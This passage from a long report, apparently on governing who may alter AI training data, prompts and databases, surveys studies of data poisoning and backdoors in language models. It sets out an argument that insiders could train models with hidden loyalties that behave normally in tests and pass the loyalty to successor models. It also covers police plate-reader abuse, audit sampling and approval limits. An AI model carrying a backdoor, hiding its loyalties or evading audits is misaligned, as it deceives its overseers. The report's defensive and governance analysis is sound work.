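In Hu and colleagues' experiment, 0.1% of the training data was 100 million tokens, or about 60,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used, which is too many for most bloggers to write. But the largest model still sometimes ran the command when the share was only 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, so their results do not show whether the number of documents or their share of the training data mattered.

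Clean training seems to work better against poison that changes a model's general preferences. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), researchers added text to public discussions in the training data to make models favour one of two names. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, chose the favoured name 73.9% of the time, compared with 55.3% for a clean model. Instruction training removed about 60% of the effect in that model and more than 85% in models roughly 10 to 20 times larger.

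The two studies' findings on whether larger models are safer seem to conflict, but the studies tested different behaviours. Clean examples constantly exercise a model's general preferences but may never contain a backdoor's trigger. If that explains the difference, developers should worry less about a thousand biased comments than about a small set of documents that all describe the same odd rule.

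Contractors need even fewer examples than website owners to poison a model. *PoisonForge* (2026) found that ten poisoned examples could bias how a fine-tuned model handled a particular task. The examples that steered answers towards mentioning years contained only seven different years, but the models then used 39 on average. A filter that searched for those seven years would therefore miss most of the effect.

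### What companies publish about who approves changes

AI companies say much more about who may copy a model than about who may change what it learns. They worry that a thief could steal a model's *weights*, the parameter values that training produces. When Anthropic introduced stricter protections in May 2025, it required two people to authorise access to weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a research group that tests AI models, lists nine elements that companies' policies share, including the security of model weights. None of the nine is specifically about who may add training data.

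Protecting a model's weights does not stop data poisoning, because an attacker who tampers with the training data can change the weights through the company's own training process, without ever accessing the file.

Some general security rules could cover training inputs. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes giving researchers only the access they need, for a limited time. A company could apply this rule to graders and datasets as easily as to passwords, and some presumably do. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI also asks companies to check training data for signs of tampering, which helps to detect bad inputs but does not determine who may add them.

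Companies publish *system cards*, reports on a model's training and tests, but these may include little about where the data came from. OpenAI's card for its o3 and o4-mini models lists the sources as the public internet, outside partners, users, and human trainers and researchers. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* quotes this list and scores the company zero on disclosure of how it acquires data. The card shows that contractors and users can influence the model but doesn't identify who checks their contributions.

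Safety frameworks mostly concern what a finished or nearly finished model can do. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. These people may never see the list of people who can edit a model's training tasks, even if they decide that the model is too dangerous to release.

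OpenAI came closer to regulating inputs in September 2026, when its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a company should have to document its safety measures before continuing any reinforcement learning of its most advanced models. Under the proposed process, which 卜 describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, software and people review the datasets, staff adjust the graders, and AI agents look for flawed tasks. Someone outside the group that wrote the safety argument writes a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. The head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the argument, and each can veto the training run.

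The individual vetoes are a safeguard because an advocate of the run has to convince all three reviewers. But the reviewers approve the run as a whole, which may contain thousands of tasks, and don't approve each addition to it. They depend on the people who checked the datasets, much as the officials who approved the strike in Belgrade depended on the analyst who had located the building. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they would not have stopped somebody from editing a chatbot's system prompt, as happened at xAI.

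OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, covers a model's move from research to employee use and then to public release. A model must pass a safety review before each move, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The company can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These rules control what a model may do and where it may run, but they do not set out who may add a document to its training data, change a grader or edit its prompt. Stopping a model also does not undo what it has already learned from a bad document.

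OpenAI's own models make it harder to say who counts as an insider. Once employees start using a new model, it can access the company's source code and internal systems, which OpenAI regards as a large change in risk. A model with permission to edit training code might be able to influence its successor. OpenAI monitors all internal use and, by default, requires an automated reviewer to check risky actions when employees use its coding agent.

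Companies may have rules that they do not publish. Software engineers routinely review one another's changes, and a company might reasonably keep details from attackers. But xAI also had reviewers in February 2025, and only after the change became public did outsiders learn how little those reviewers had checked.

### Could an insider give a model hidden loyalties?

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a few insiders with access to a model's instructions and training data could use it to seize political power. Plotters normally need the help of many soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse. They would need fewer people if AI systems did much of that work. The head of an AI company, or somebody else with enough access, could train its models to serve him secretly while behaving normally in tests. Governments and armies might then adopt the models. The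 paper also warns that disloyal models could pass on their loyalties when they helped to build the next generation. By then, few human employees might understand the training well enough to notice.

Some of the steps are plausible. The February change to Grok gave the chatbot a crude loyalty to the company's owner, apparently without an order from him. Users found the change because the instruction was written in the prompt. Hu and colleagues showed that training can plant a rule without putting an instruction in the prompt or lowering the model's test scores.

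The rest of the argument is much less certain. The agent in their experiment ran one fixed command when it saw one kind of trigger. A secretly loyal model would have to recognise what helped its master in situations nobody had foreseen, and hide its loyalty in all others. No published experiment has produced anything close to this. An insider who tried might produce something as obvious as Grok's answers about South Africa. Armies could also buy models from several companies, so one company's insiders could not control them all.

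Investigators may be able to find a hidden aim if they have enough access. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to exploit the known errors of reward models and asked four teams to discover what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. This is encouraging for investigators inside a company, but the teams knew there was something to find, and an insider who had planted a hidden loyalty might be able to restrict what investigators saw.

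Rank matters more in this scenario than in most cases of poisoning. Requiring a colleague's approval would make it harder for a junior engineer to plant a loyalty in a model, but a chief executive may be able to choose or dismiss the colleague. OpenAI's proposed vetoes offer some protection, because a head of safety could stop a training run that the chief executive wanted, although all three people with a veto work for him.

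## How to record and audit who put in what

xAI did not tell the public who had edited Grok's instructions without authorisation in May 2025. A company may have good reasons not to publish the name, but it needs to know it. Otherwise it cannot find other changes the same person made, and suspicion may fall on an innocent colleague.

### What the record must hold

The *provenance* of an input is the record of where it came from, who entered it and what has changed it since. An auditor also needs to know what the input led to.

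| What to record | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Who entered the item, and when | Find that person's other entries |
| Which permission they used | Tell someone who broke a rule from someone whose access was too broad |
| Where the information came from | Find other entries from a source that proves unreliable |
| The stated reason | Compare it with the case file |
| Who checked the entry, and what they looked at | Tell a real check from a click |
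| What action followed | Find the people it affected |
| What somebody later found wrong | Correct every copy and calculate error rates |

Organisations probably leave out the last two most often, because staff learn them after the entry is made, often while using different software. The analyst's 2019 note about the school in Minab was not linked to the target record it concerned. Software should fill in as much of the record as possible automatically, and the person who makes an entry should not be able to alter its record afterwards.

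### Tracing a search back to its author

The company Flock Safety has more than 120,000 roadside cameras that photograph passing cars. US police officers at about 7,000 agencies can type in a licence plate and see where the cameras have recorded it. They don't need a warrant, and normally nobody has to approve the search, so whoever types the plate decides whether the police track that car.

The New Bedford Light (2026) describes how investigators in New Bedford, Massachusetts, reconstructed one officer's searches. On 11 June 2026, the officer looked up the name and date of birth of her ex-girlfriend's new partner in one police database. A minute later she got the woman's plate number from a second database, and seven minutes after that she entered it in Flock. She gave "traffic infraction" as the reason.

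The investigators needed records from all three systems to establish where the plate number had come from. The officer said the searches were part of a drug case based on an informant's tip, but the investigators found no sign of such a case, and the informant denied giving her the tip. She had searched for her ex-girlfriend's car 658 times since January and for the new partner's car 229 times in about seven weeks. The police chief recommended her dismissal.

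Even here the trail was incomplete. A colleague admitted running searches for her without asking why, and could not remember how many. Anyone who read only the log would have attributed those searches to him. Shared logins cause the same problem. Prosecutors in Indianapolis charged an officer who allegedly used a colleague's login to track his ex-wife more than 1,000 times, according to *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* (2026) by the Institute for Justice, a law firm that is suing two cities over their plate readers. Croft's *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool* (2026) reports that a man in Georgia is accused of using a sheriff's office's system more than 60 times in three weeks, after he had left his job there. Each employee therefore needs a separate account, which the organisation should close when they leave.

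Bulk uploads can also leave gaps in the audit trail. If an officer pastes 1,200 names into a tracking program, the log may contain a single line for the whole upload. Each name needs its own source and reason, plus a batch number that lets an auditor find the other 1,199. When one agency copies another's list, the copy should keep the original entry's identification number. Otherwise a correction may never reach the copy, which is why a judge had to order the government to trace Rahinah Ibrahim's wrong watchlist entry through its databases.

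If an AI agent works under an employee's login, everything it enters will appear in the log under the employee's name, even if the agent was following instructions in a stranger's email. The agent should have its own account, and the log should list the employee it was working for and the documents it read before acting.

### How many entries to sample

An auditor can rarely check every entry, so she may draw some at random. If a fraction *p* of a long list is faulty, the chance that a sample of *n* entries contains at least one fault is

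1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of entries are faulty, an auditor needs to check 299 random entries for a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty one, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. If only 0.1% are faulty, she needs to check 2,995. These figures assume that she recognises every fault she sees. If she recognises only half, she needs to check 598 entries at the 1% fault rate, because only 0.5% of entries have faults she would recognise.

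A sample can also estimate how much of a list is right. If 270 of 300 entries are correct, the estimate is 90%, and its 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300) = 0.034

or about 3.4 percentage points. As with the sample of Lavender's list in Gaza, the result applies only to the list that she sampled, so she has to draw another if somebody changes a threshold or new people start contributing entries.

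A random sample of all searches can easily miss one dishonest person among many honest ones. An audit in Little Rock, Arkansas, found that an officer had searched for his ex-girlfriend's plates 28 times in ten days. If his department ran 10,000 searches a quarter, a random sample of 299 would have only a 57% chance of including any of the 28. The auditor can do better by sampling each officer's searches separately. If a third of an officer's searches are improper, ten random ones have a 98% chance of including at least one. For a department with 50 officers, that means checking 500 searches each quarter.

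### Planting errors on purpose

An organisation can measure how many faults its reviewers miss by planting some. Someone outside the review team enters items she knows are wrong, gives a list of them to a third person, and counts how many the reviewers catch. Researchers did something similar when they put dangerous commands into programmers' approval requests.

Such a test could settle a dispute about Audit Assistance, the tool that Flock launched in April 2026 to detect suspicious searches. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, points out that nobody knows how many officers misuse the system, so the tool might be catching 95% of them or only 5%. A police department could ask ten volunteers to search repeatedly for their own cars, giving false reasons. A tool that catches 95% of such cases would probably flag nine or ten of the volunteers, while one that catches 5% would rarely flag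 more than two. A precise estimate would take more test cases. If the tool caught 30 out of 30, the department could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 10% of such cases.

Real cases may be harder to catch than the planted ones, though. The New Bedford investigators also found that a sergeant had searched for one woman's plate three times, apparently because she was his ex. A test in which a volunteer searches for her own car 600 times would not show whether the tool could catch the sergeant's three searches.

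A planted entry must also not cause the action it is meant to test. A made-up name on a watchlist might match a real traveller, so somebody has to withdraw it before the list reaches an airport. The organisation has to record its tests in advance, because otherwise anyone caught misusing the system can claim to have been testing it. The New Bedford officer said she was doing this in some of her searches, and an Idaho sheriff who had repeatedly looked up his wife's car said he was checking that the system worked.

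### Patterns in one person's entries

Flock's Audit Assistance compares an agency's searches with its usual activity. It checks for patterns such as repeated searches for one license plate or bursts of searches in the middle of the night, according to *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026), a Washington Post article republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Flock keeps the exact criteria secret so that officers cannot work around them.

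The reasons people give can also form a pattern. The New Bedford sergeant gave six different reasons for searching for his girlfriend's plate, including trespass, a hit and run, and a welfare check. Each was plausible by itself, but it would be odd for one woman to be involved in all of them.

An unusual pattern does not prove misuse. A New Bedford detective had entered "welfare check" more than 200 times, over 70 of them for the same plate. The tool flagged the detective too, but investigators concluded that every search was for police work. When misuse is rare, even a good tool will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose ten of 1,000 officers misuse a system, and a tool flags nine of them along with 5% of the others. It will flag about 59 officers, of whom 50 have done nothing wrong. These false alarms matter because Flock plans to automatically lock out officers whose searches look abnormal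 until an administrator has reviewed the searches.

Where entries go through review, an auditor can also compare how often reviewers reject each person's entries. She should be careful when a person has made only a few entries. If reviewers reject 5% of entries on average, about 7.5% of ordinary contributors with 20 entries each will have three or more rejected by chance. A person with no rejected entries may be very careful, or the reviewer may be a friend who approves them too easily.

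Comparing people with their colleagues is a poor way to detect misuse if the colleagues also misuse the system. A department in Niceville, Florida, fired an officer over 192 improper searches. He told the Post that nearly everyone there misused the system, but his chief replied that an audit had found only one offender. If the officer was right, his searches might have looked fairly normal for that department, so an auditor should also compare each department with similar ones.

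### Why earlier logs had not exposed the officers

In August 2026, police in Shively, Kentucky, switched on Audit Assistance, which immediately flagged one officer. Police arrested him the next day. WDRB (2026) reports that he had made 2,048 searches since 1 January for two vehicles linked to the mother of his child. He had entered a drug investigation as the reason, but no such case involved her. NBC Palm Springs' *Kentucky Officer Accused of Misusing Flock Cameras 2,000 Times* reports that he made 241 of the searches while she had a protective order against him. He is charged with official misconduct and unlawful access to a computer.

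The searches averaged about 16 a day for four months. The department had been auditing Flock searches every 90 days, so at least one audit should have taken place during that time. The chief has not explained publicly why it found nothing. An auditor who read the log line by line would have seen one ordinary-looking drug search after another. But if she had sorted the log by plate, which doesn't require AI, she could hardly have missed two plates with about 2,000 searches between them.

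Other departments did no audits. Under New Bedford's policy, audits "should" happen regularly, but the police chief confirmed that there had been none before July 2026. Supervisors had reviewed searches instead, without catching either officer. Many departments also accepted searches with no case number, which made the stated reasons hard to check. Flock did not let agencies require case numbers until July 2025.

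As a result, outsiders often discovered the misuse first. The Institute for Justice has compiled dozens of cases in which officers allegedly tracked partners, exes or people they wanted to date. Only a few were first uncovered by internal investigations. Most were discovered after victims complained to the police, and several others after reporters noticed odd patterns in public logs. In Milwaukee, the victims found nearly 180 searches by looking up their own plates on Have I Been Flocked, a website that collects logs released by police.

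The new tool has found things that earlier audits missed. Croft reports that the police department in Savannah, Georgia, fired six employees after the tool flagged possible misuse. The mayor said "the safeguards worked". They did eventually, but safeguards can act too late. In Lufkin, Texas, an officer is accused of running over 10,000 searches on his ex-girlfriend and her acquaintances before his arrest, according to the Institute for Justice. A better measure of an audit is how many wrong entries a person can make before someone stops them.

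Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, agrees with the mayor. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026), another republished Post investigation, he said that some misuse was inevitable and that Flock's job was to help departments catch it. The Post had found at least 50 officers accused of misusing plate readers, 46 of them with Flock's system. Flock replied that offenders were a small share of its 140,000 active users. The 46 officers amount to about one user in 3,000, but that counts only people who were caught, and the Post soon confirmed more than a dozen further cases.

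Langley also said he had not made the safeguards compulsory earlier because he expected local officials to do so. About a third of agencies had switched on Audit Assistance by August. He has since changed his mind. *Too Little, Too Late*, a response from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, quotes him as saying of case numbers, "I think it should be required."

Langley promised in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (2026) that by the end of the year every police customer would have to use Audit Assistance and enter a case code for each search. Officers will be able to skip the code in an emergency, but the software will flag those searches for review.

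The ACLU doubts that this will help much, because officers got past an earlier filter by typing "investigation" or even "hehehe" as the reason for a search. A case code is more useful than a typed reason, because a supervisor can look up the case and see whether the car is connected to it. But an officer can enter the number of a real but unrelated case, so the code will deter him only if he expects somebody to check.

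### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act will make some logging compulsory for *high-risk* AI systems, which include many of those used in policing, hiring and credit scoring. Under Article 12, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that its maker and users can spot risks and monitor how it works.

The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as software that searches camera footage for known faces. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database that the system checked, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. They do not have to show who added a face to the database, or why. If the police stopped an innocent man because somebody had put his photograph on the wrong list, the required entries would identify the officers who confirmed the match but not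 who made the mistake.

Article 26, also on the European Commission's site, requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. Six months can be too short. A police force that deleted its logs after that time would have lost the record of the Kentucky officer's January searches by August. The FBI agent who filled in Ibrahim's form wrongly did not learn of the mistake for almost nine years. An organisation should keep logs for as long as errors usually take to be discovered, which for a watchlist may be many years.

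These duties were supposed to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The text published by the Council of the EU (2026) sets new dates of 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those in policing and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

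Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private company could therefore keep using an unchanged older system and never have to meet the Act's logging rules. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it will not require armed forces to record who adds a name to a target list.

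### Who should read the logs

Some police chiefs administer their department's Flock account. One in a small Georgia town looked up the license plates of his ex-girlfriend and her daughter roughly 600 times, often between midnight and 4 a.m. The ex-girlfriend asked the Post, "who do you turn the chief of police in to?" An auditor should not report to anyone whose entries she audits. A city manager, a state agency or another police force could audit a small police department. Langley has said he hopes local mayors and city managers will push for regular audits.

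An independent auditor still needs the whole log. *Bluffton Audits Its Own Searches. It Cannot Audit the Other 4,000 Agencies* (2026), an article on the campaign site DeFlock The USA, describes a South Carolina town where civilians audit police searches and software looks for anomalies. Neither check covers searches of the town's cameras by thousands of outside agencies. Flock, the camera company, gives each agency a log of outsiders' searches, but it removed officers' names and plate numbers from that log in December 2025, according to Have I Been Flocked?'s *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data*. Without them, the town cannot tell whether an outside officer has searched for the same car repeatedly.

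Flock had a reason for this. 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error* reports that police departments had released logs without hiding the plates, which exposed millions of surveillance targets and many active investigations. Flock said this endangered officers, and a suspect could presumably have found out that the police were looking for his car. But the Milwaukee victims needed plate numbers to discover that an officer was tracking them.

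Flock could replace each officer's name and each plate with a code that stays the same across searches. Reporters and other agencies could then count repeated searches without learning whose car it was, and an independent auditor could hold the key. Someone who knew the exact time of one search might still work out the codes, so publishing the log after a delay would be safer.

Employees may object that logs are a form of surveillance. A log can reveal when people work, how fast they work and how often they make mistakes, and a manager could use it to find a pretext for dismissing a critic. Some useful checks are even more intrusive. In Security Management's *Clocking Flock*, Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for Massachusetts police chiefs, advises departments to look out for searches of license plates belonging to officers' spouses, former partners and acquaintances. To do this routinely, a department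 would need a list of its officers' past relationships.

The objection is weaker for a police officer who can track any car in the country than for a clerk who updates addresses, because the officer's searches are surveillance too. An organisation can also limit what it collects and who sees it. It can log entries and searches but not every keystroke, ask about personal relationships only after some other sign of misuse, and record who reads the logs. It should also promise not to use the logs to measure productivity. If employees expect every rejected entry to count against them, they may stop reporting their own mistakes, and those reports are often the quickest way to find an error.

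Staff should at least know what the organisation records. Article 26 of the AI Act will require employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system on them, and software that monitors employees' behaviour can count as high-risk. Telling staff may also make the audit more effective. Atstupenas argues that officers behave differently when they know somebody reads the logs, and that the certainty of review deters misuse more than the severity of punishment.

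## How to decide who gets the permission

An audit finds misuse of a permission only after it has happened, so an organisation also has to decide in advance who may enter what. In 2025, the British tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), stopped benefit payments to thousands of families who were entitled to them, partly because no senior official was responsible for that decision.

### Child Benefit and the missing check

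HMRC pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants generally have to live in the UK, but some move abroad without telling HMRC. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), the Home Office compared airline data with HMRC's list of claimants and gave HMRC the details of people who seemed to have been away for more than 12 weeks. HMRC opened enquiries, suspended payments immediately and asked the claimants to prove that they lived in the UK.

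HMRC knew that the data could mislead, because airlines record an intention to travel and people cancel trips. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked whether each claimant still had a job in the UK, which removed 12% of the matches. When HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, it had to use temporary staff. It judged the check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process, after the suspension. The government said the aim was to "streamline the process" (UK Parliament, 2025). The Home Office also began searching five years of travel instead of one.

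HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries before it paused the scheme in October. The National Audit Office estimates that 38% of the cases were ineligible, while 59% were eligible or dropped out after an employment check. About 14,000 families therefore lost payments they were apparently entitled to. The true number may be lower, because HMRC had begun to let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents. Some claimants had flown out of Northern Ireland and come home across the land border with Ireland, so the flight data made them look as if they had never returned.

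Operational staff had agreed to drop the early check without a formal risk assessment. HMRC had predicted that the scheme would save £14 for every £1 spent, whereas the government usually asks for at least £3. If that prediction was roughly right, the scheme could have cost four times as much and still met the standard, so HMRC could probably have afforded to wait for trained staff.

### Four ways to allocate the permission

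An invented benefits agency makes the alternatives easier to compare. It pays each claimant £100 a week, and its software suspends payments on any flagged claim unless a reviewer removes the flag first. Each week, caseworkers enter 100 flags, a data vendor adds 60 from commercial address records, and an AI agent adds 40 from claimants' letters. A manager controls how many years of records the vendor searches and how many letters the agent reads.

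The agency could *centralise* the permission by giving it to the person who would have to approve the action. If the manager spent ten minutes on each flag, 200 flags a week would take her 33 hours. Centralising is too slow for routine flags but suits rare decisions with wide effects, such as hiring the vendor or extending its search. When more flags arrive than she can review, she either lets them build up or approves flags she has barely read, which gives her staff the real authority.

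Delegating the permission to people who know the facts takes much less time. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compared delegating a decision to a better-informed subordinate with asking that subordinate for advice. He found that the superior does better to delegate unless the difference between their interests is large relative to her uncertainty.

For example, suppose the right number of home visits in a district next month is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The local office knows the number but always wants ten more visits than the manager does. If she delegates the decision, she gets ten visits too many. If she asks for the number and believes the answer, the office will exaggerate. The most it can credibly tell her is whether the number is above or below 30, and she then chooses the middle of that range, 65 or 15. (If the right number is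 exactly 30, the office wants 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so it gains nothing by lying.) Her typical error is then about 18 visits, compared with ten if she delegates. Delegation is better unless the office wants about 29 or more extra visits.

Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the superior worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. This seems to count against approval levels. But a suspension is a yes-or-no decision, and *Accept or Reject*, a study of such decisions, did not find the same advantage for delegation. The conflict of interest may also be large. The National Audit Office concluded that HMRC gave too little attention to claimants because it was focused on detecting fraud, so it may be unwise to let a fraud team decide alone whose payments stop.

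Armed forces have a doctrine of delegation called *mission command*. A commander explains what she wants to achieve and why, sets limits, and lets her subordinates decide how to do it. They may notice changes before she does, and they can continue if they lose contact with her. This works when they are well trained and understand her purpose, but it can fail when they misread it. The Israeli officer who said he added 1,200 people to a tracking program because attacks had slowed may have thought he was doing what his superiors wanted. Software also lets one junior officer make far more decisions in a day than his commander could have expected when she delegated them.

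The agency could *split* the permission so that nobody can both enter and approve the same flag, as Clark and Wilson recommended for company accounts. This takes a second person's time and may delay the flag until that person is available. It works best if the second person looks at different evidence. It works badly in a small office at night, where the only person on duty may borrow a colleague's password.

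Finally, the agency could let anyone propose a flag, but check each one strictly before it takes effect. *Open entry* helps when important information could come from anywhere, which is why US forces accept target nominations from many organisations. Making an entry takes almost no time, but reviewers may receive a great many bad ones. Open entry also fails if entries take effect before anyone has checked them, as happened at HMRC.

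### Who decides when volume rises tenfold

An organization can combine these approaches, using a different one for each kind of input. The agency might begin with the rights below. Its reviewers report to a different manager and may remove any flag.

| Who | May do | May not do |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | Flag a claim after reading the file; restore a payment for up to a month | Review her own flags |
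| Data vendor | Send address records, which the software turns into flags | See or change the agency's files |
| AI agent | Flag a claim and quote the letter that justifies it | Remove flags or change settings |
| Manager | Set the vendor's search period and the number of letters the agent reads; pause the system | Enter or review flags |

This looks like a sensible separation of duties. Four reviewers can each spend 30 hours a week on thorough checks. A check takes 40 minutes, so together they can check 180 flags a week. They choose the flags at random, and the software acts on the rest. Suppose that 10% of the caseworkers' flags, 30% of the vendor's and 20% of the agent's are wrong, and that a thorough check always reveals the mistake.

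The manager then extends the vendor's search from one year to five and lets the agent read every letter instead of a sample. The vendor now produces 1,200 flags a week and the agent 700, while the caseworkers still enter 100.

| Each week | 200 flags | 2,000 flags |
|---|---|---|
| Flags that reviewers check | 180 | 180 |
| Unchecked flags from caseworkers | 10 | 91 |
| Unchecked flags from the vendor | 6 | 1,092 |
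| Unchecked flags from the AI agent | 4 | 637 |
| Wrong suspensions | about 4 | about 464 |

The reviewers now check only 9% of the flags instead of 90%, and wrong suspensions have risen about 130-fold, even though nobody's rights have changed and the reviewers work as hard as before. The vendor in effect decides more than half of all cases, although the agency may still think of it as a supplier of addresses. When the vendor sends a wrong record, the claimant now loses her payment with probability 0.91, up from 0.10.

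The manager never entered a name, but her two changes added 1,800 flags a week. She decided how many families would lose payments, while the vendor and the agent decided which ones. An agency that restricted only who could enter flags would have missed the permission to make changes like hers, which was the most powerful one in the system.

### What should raise the approval level

The approval level should depend on how much harm an entry, or a set of entries, is likely to do after the later checks. A rough estimate is

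expected harm = n × q × (1 − c) × h

where *n* is the number of entries, *q* is the share that are wrong, *c* is the share of wrong entries that later checks stop in time, and *h* is the harm from each wrong entry that gets through. Severity raises *h*, and so does irreversibility. A family can recover from a suspension more easily if the agency restores the money within a day than if they have already lost their home.

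A wrong suspension that lasts three weeks costs a family at least £300. At the original volume, one caseworker's flag has an expected harm of 1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × £300 = £3. The vendor's weekly file after the change has an expected harm of 1,200 × 0.3 × 0.91 × £300, or about £98,000. If the agency requires a director's signature to spend £100,000, it should probably require one before it acts on a file like this. The manager's decision to extend the search has effects every week, so it should require a higher level of approval than any single file.

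Some entries need senior approval even if mistakes are rare, because an average can hide a disaster and correcting a record cannot reverse a death. The agency should also measure *c* at its current volume, preferably by planting known errors. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), suggests tracking how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond, though a low override rate alone does not prove rubber-stamping.

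The same framework describes how Dayos, an automation company, applied similar factors to its own IT requests. Dayos scored each kind of request on its severity, reversibility and whether a human could realistically review it. An agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits some of them every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a solution and an engineer must approve it. The agent may not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos does not appear to have scored the number of requests, though 5,000 wrong password resets would be much more serious than one.

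Organisations should apply approval limits to the cumulative number of entries, not just to each batch. If the agency requires the manager's approval for any batch of more than 100 flags, an employee can submit 20 batches of 99 and suspend 1,980 claims without asking her. He may do this without intending to avoid the rule. Under the Israeli order of 7 October 2023, a mid-ranking officer could approve a strike that endangered up to 20 civilians, so a hundred such strikes could endanger 2,000 people without any one strike exceeding the limit. US banks face a similar problem when customers split cash deposits to avoid the $10,000 reporting threshold, and the banks must add together the deposits they know a customer made on the same day.

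The agency should therefore count flags over a rolling period, such as the past seven days, and across all the accounts and batches that one person controls. It also needs a total for the whole system, because 50 caseworkers who each stay within a limit of 20 can still enter 1,000 flags. A separate count for each region might have shown sooner that the Home Office's method was singling out travellers from Northern Ireland.

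### Tools for limiting a permission

*Least privilege* means giving a person or program only the access that a task requires. It is one of the controls in SP 800-53, the general security catalogue of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The principle is harder to apply to an AI agent, because nobody may know in advance what it will need to do. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft NIST paper, asks how to apply least privilege in such cases, how an agent can prove its authority to act, and how to link its actions to the person who authorised them. It also proposes tracking where an agent's prompts and data came from, so that an organisation can consider this when deciding what the agent may do.

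NIST has not yet settled these questions. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session by one of the paper's authors, reports more than 600 formal responses and describes the demonstration project as still planned in November. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* also lists tailored controls for single agents and groups of agents among its proposed work. (The project replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in its name in October, following an executive order.)

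IMDA recommends limiting an agent's authority in scope and time, preventing the agent from passing it on, and not letting a user give an agent more access than the user has. It also recommends blocking a forbidden tool in software instead of telling the agent not to use it. The benefits agency could let its AI agent write only to a list of drafts. A misleading letter might then lead to a bad draft, but the agent could not suspend a payment.

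*Two-person entry* requires two authorised people to agree before the software accepts an input. SP 800-53 calls this dual authorisation and suggests rotating the people involved to make collusion harder. The agency could require it for changes to the vendor's search period, which happen a few times a year. Requiring it for every flag would take much more time and make people more likely to approve flags without checking them carefully.

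*Caps* limit the damage when other controls fail. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company described in IMDA's framework, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the head of human resources specifies which employees' records the agent may use and sets a maximum total payment, equal to base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits. The maximum prevents the agent from emptying the company's account, though it doesn't ensure that each employee gets the right amount.

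When HMRC restarted its scheme in March 2026, it capped new cases at 50 a week and later raised the cap to 100. It also restored the early employment check and gave people a month to prove their eligibility before it suspended payments. That month reduced the power of the Home Office's list without changing who supplied it.

The invented agency could cap suspensions at the 180 flags its reviewers can check. The other 1,820 would wait. About three-quarters of those would be correct, so the agency would pay roughly £136,000 in the first week to people who were not entitled to it. Checking all 2,000 flags would take 45 reviewers, 41 more than it has. If each costs £1,000 a week, the extra reviewers would cost £41,000, so hiring them would save money even before counting the harm to families. If the agency could not find enough trained reviewers, it should reduce the number of flags.

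Permissions and entries should also have expiry dates. A caseworker who moves to another department should lose her access automatically, and a flag that nobody has confirmed within four weeks should lapse. The agency would then resume the payment, so a neglected case would no longer leave a family without money indefinitely.

*Emergency permissions* let people act quickly but expire soon afterwards. Suppose a criminal group submits 300 false claims on a Friday night. A duty officer might be allowed to suspend up to 300 claims for 48 hours. The payments would then resume unless a second person had confirmed the suspensions. SP 800-53 similarly includes a control that automatically removes or disables temporary and emergency accounts after a set time.

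The permission list must also have a named owner, who should know everyone who can enter items, change settings or approve exceptions, including people who can do so only because the software doesn't stop them. IMDA recommends a central register of agents and their permissions. HMRC's scheme had no single senior owner, so staff could remove an important check without asking anyone responsible for the whole scheme. The owner should need someone else's approval to give herself new permissions, because otherwise she could bypass everyone else.

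### Legal duties

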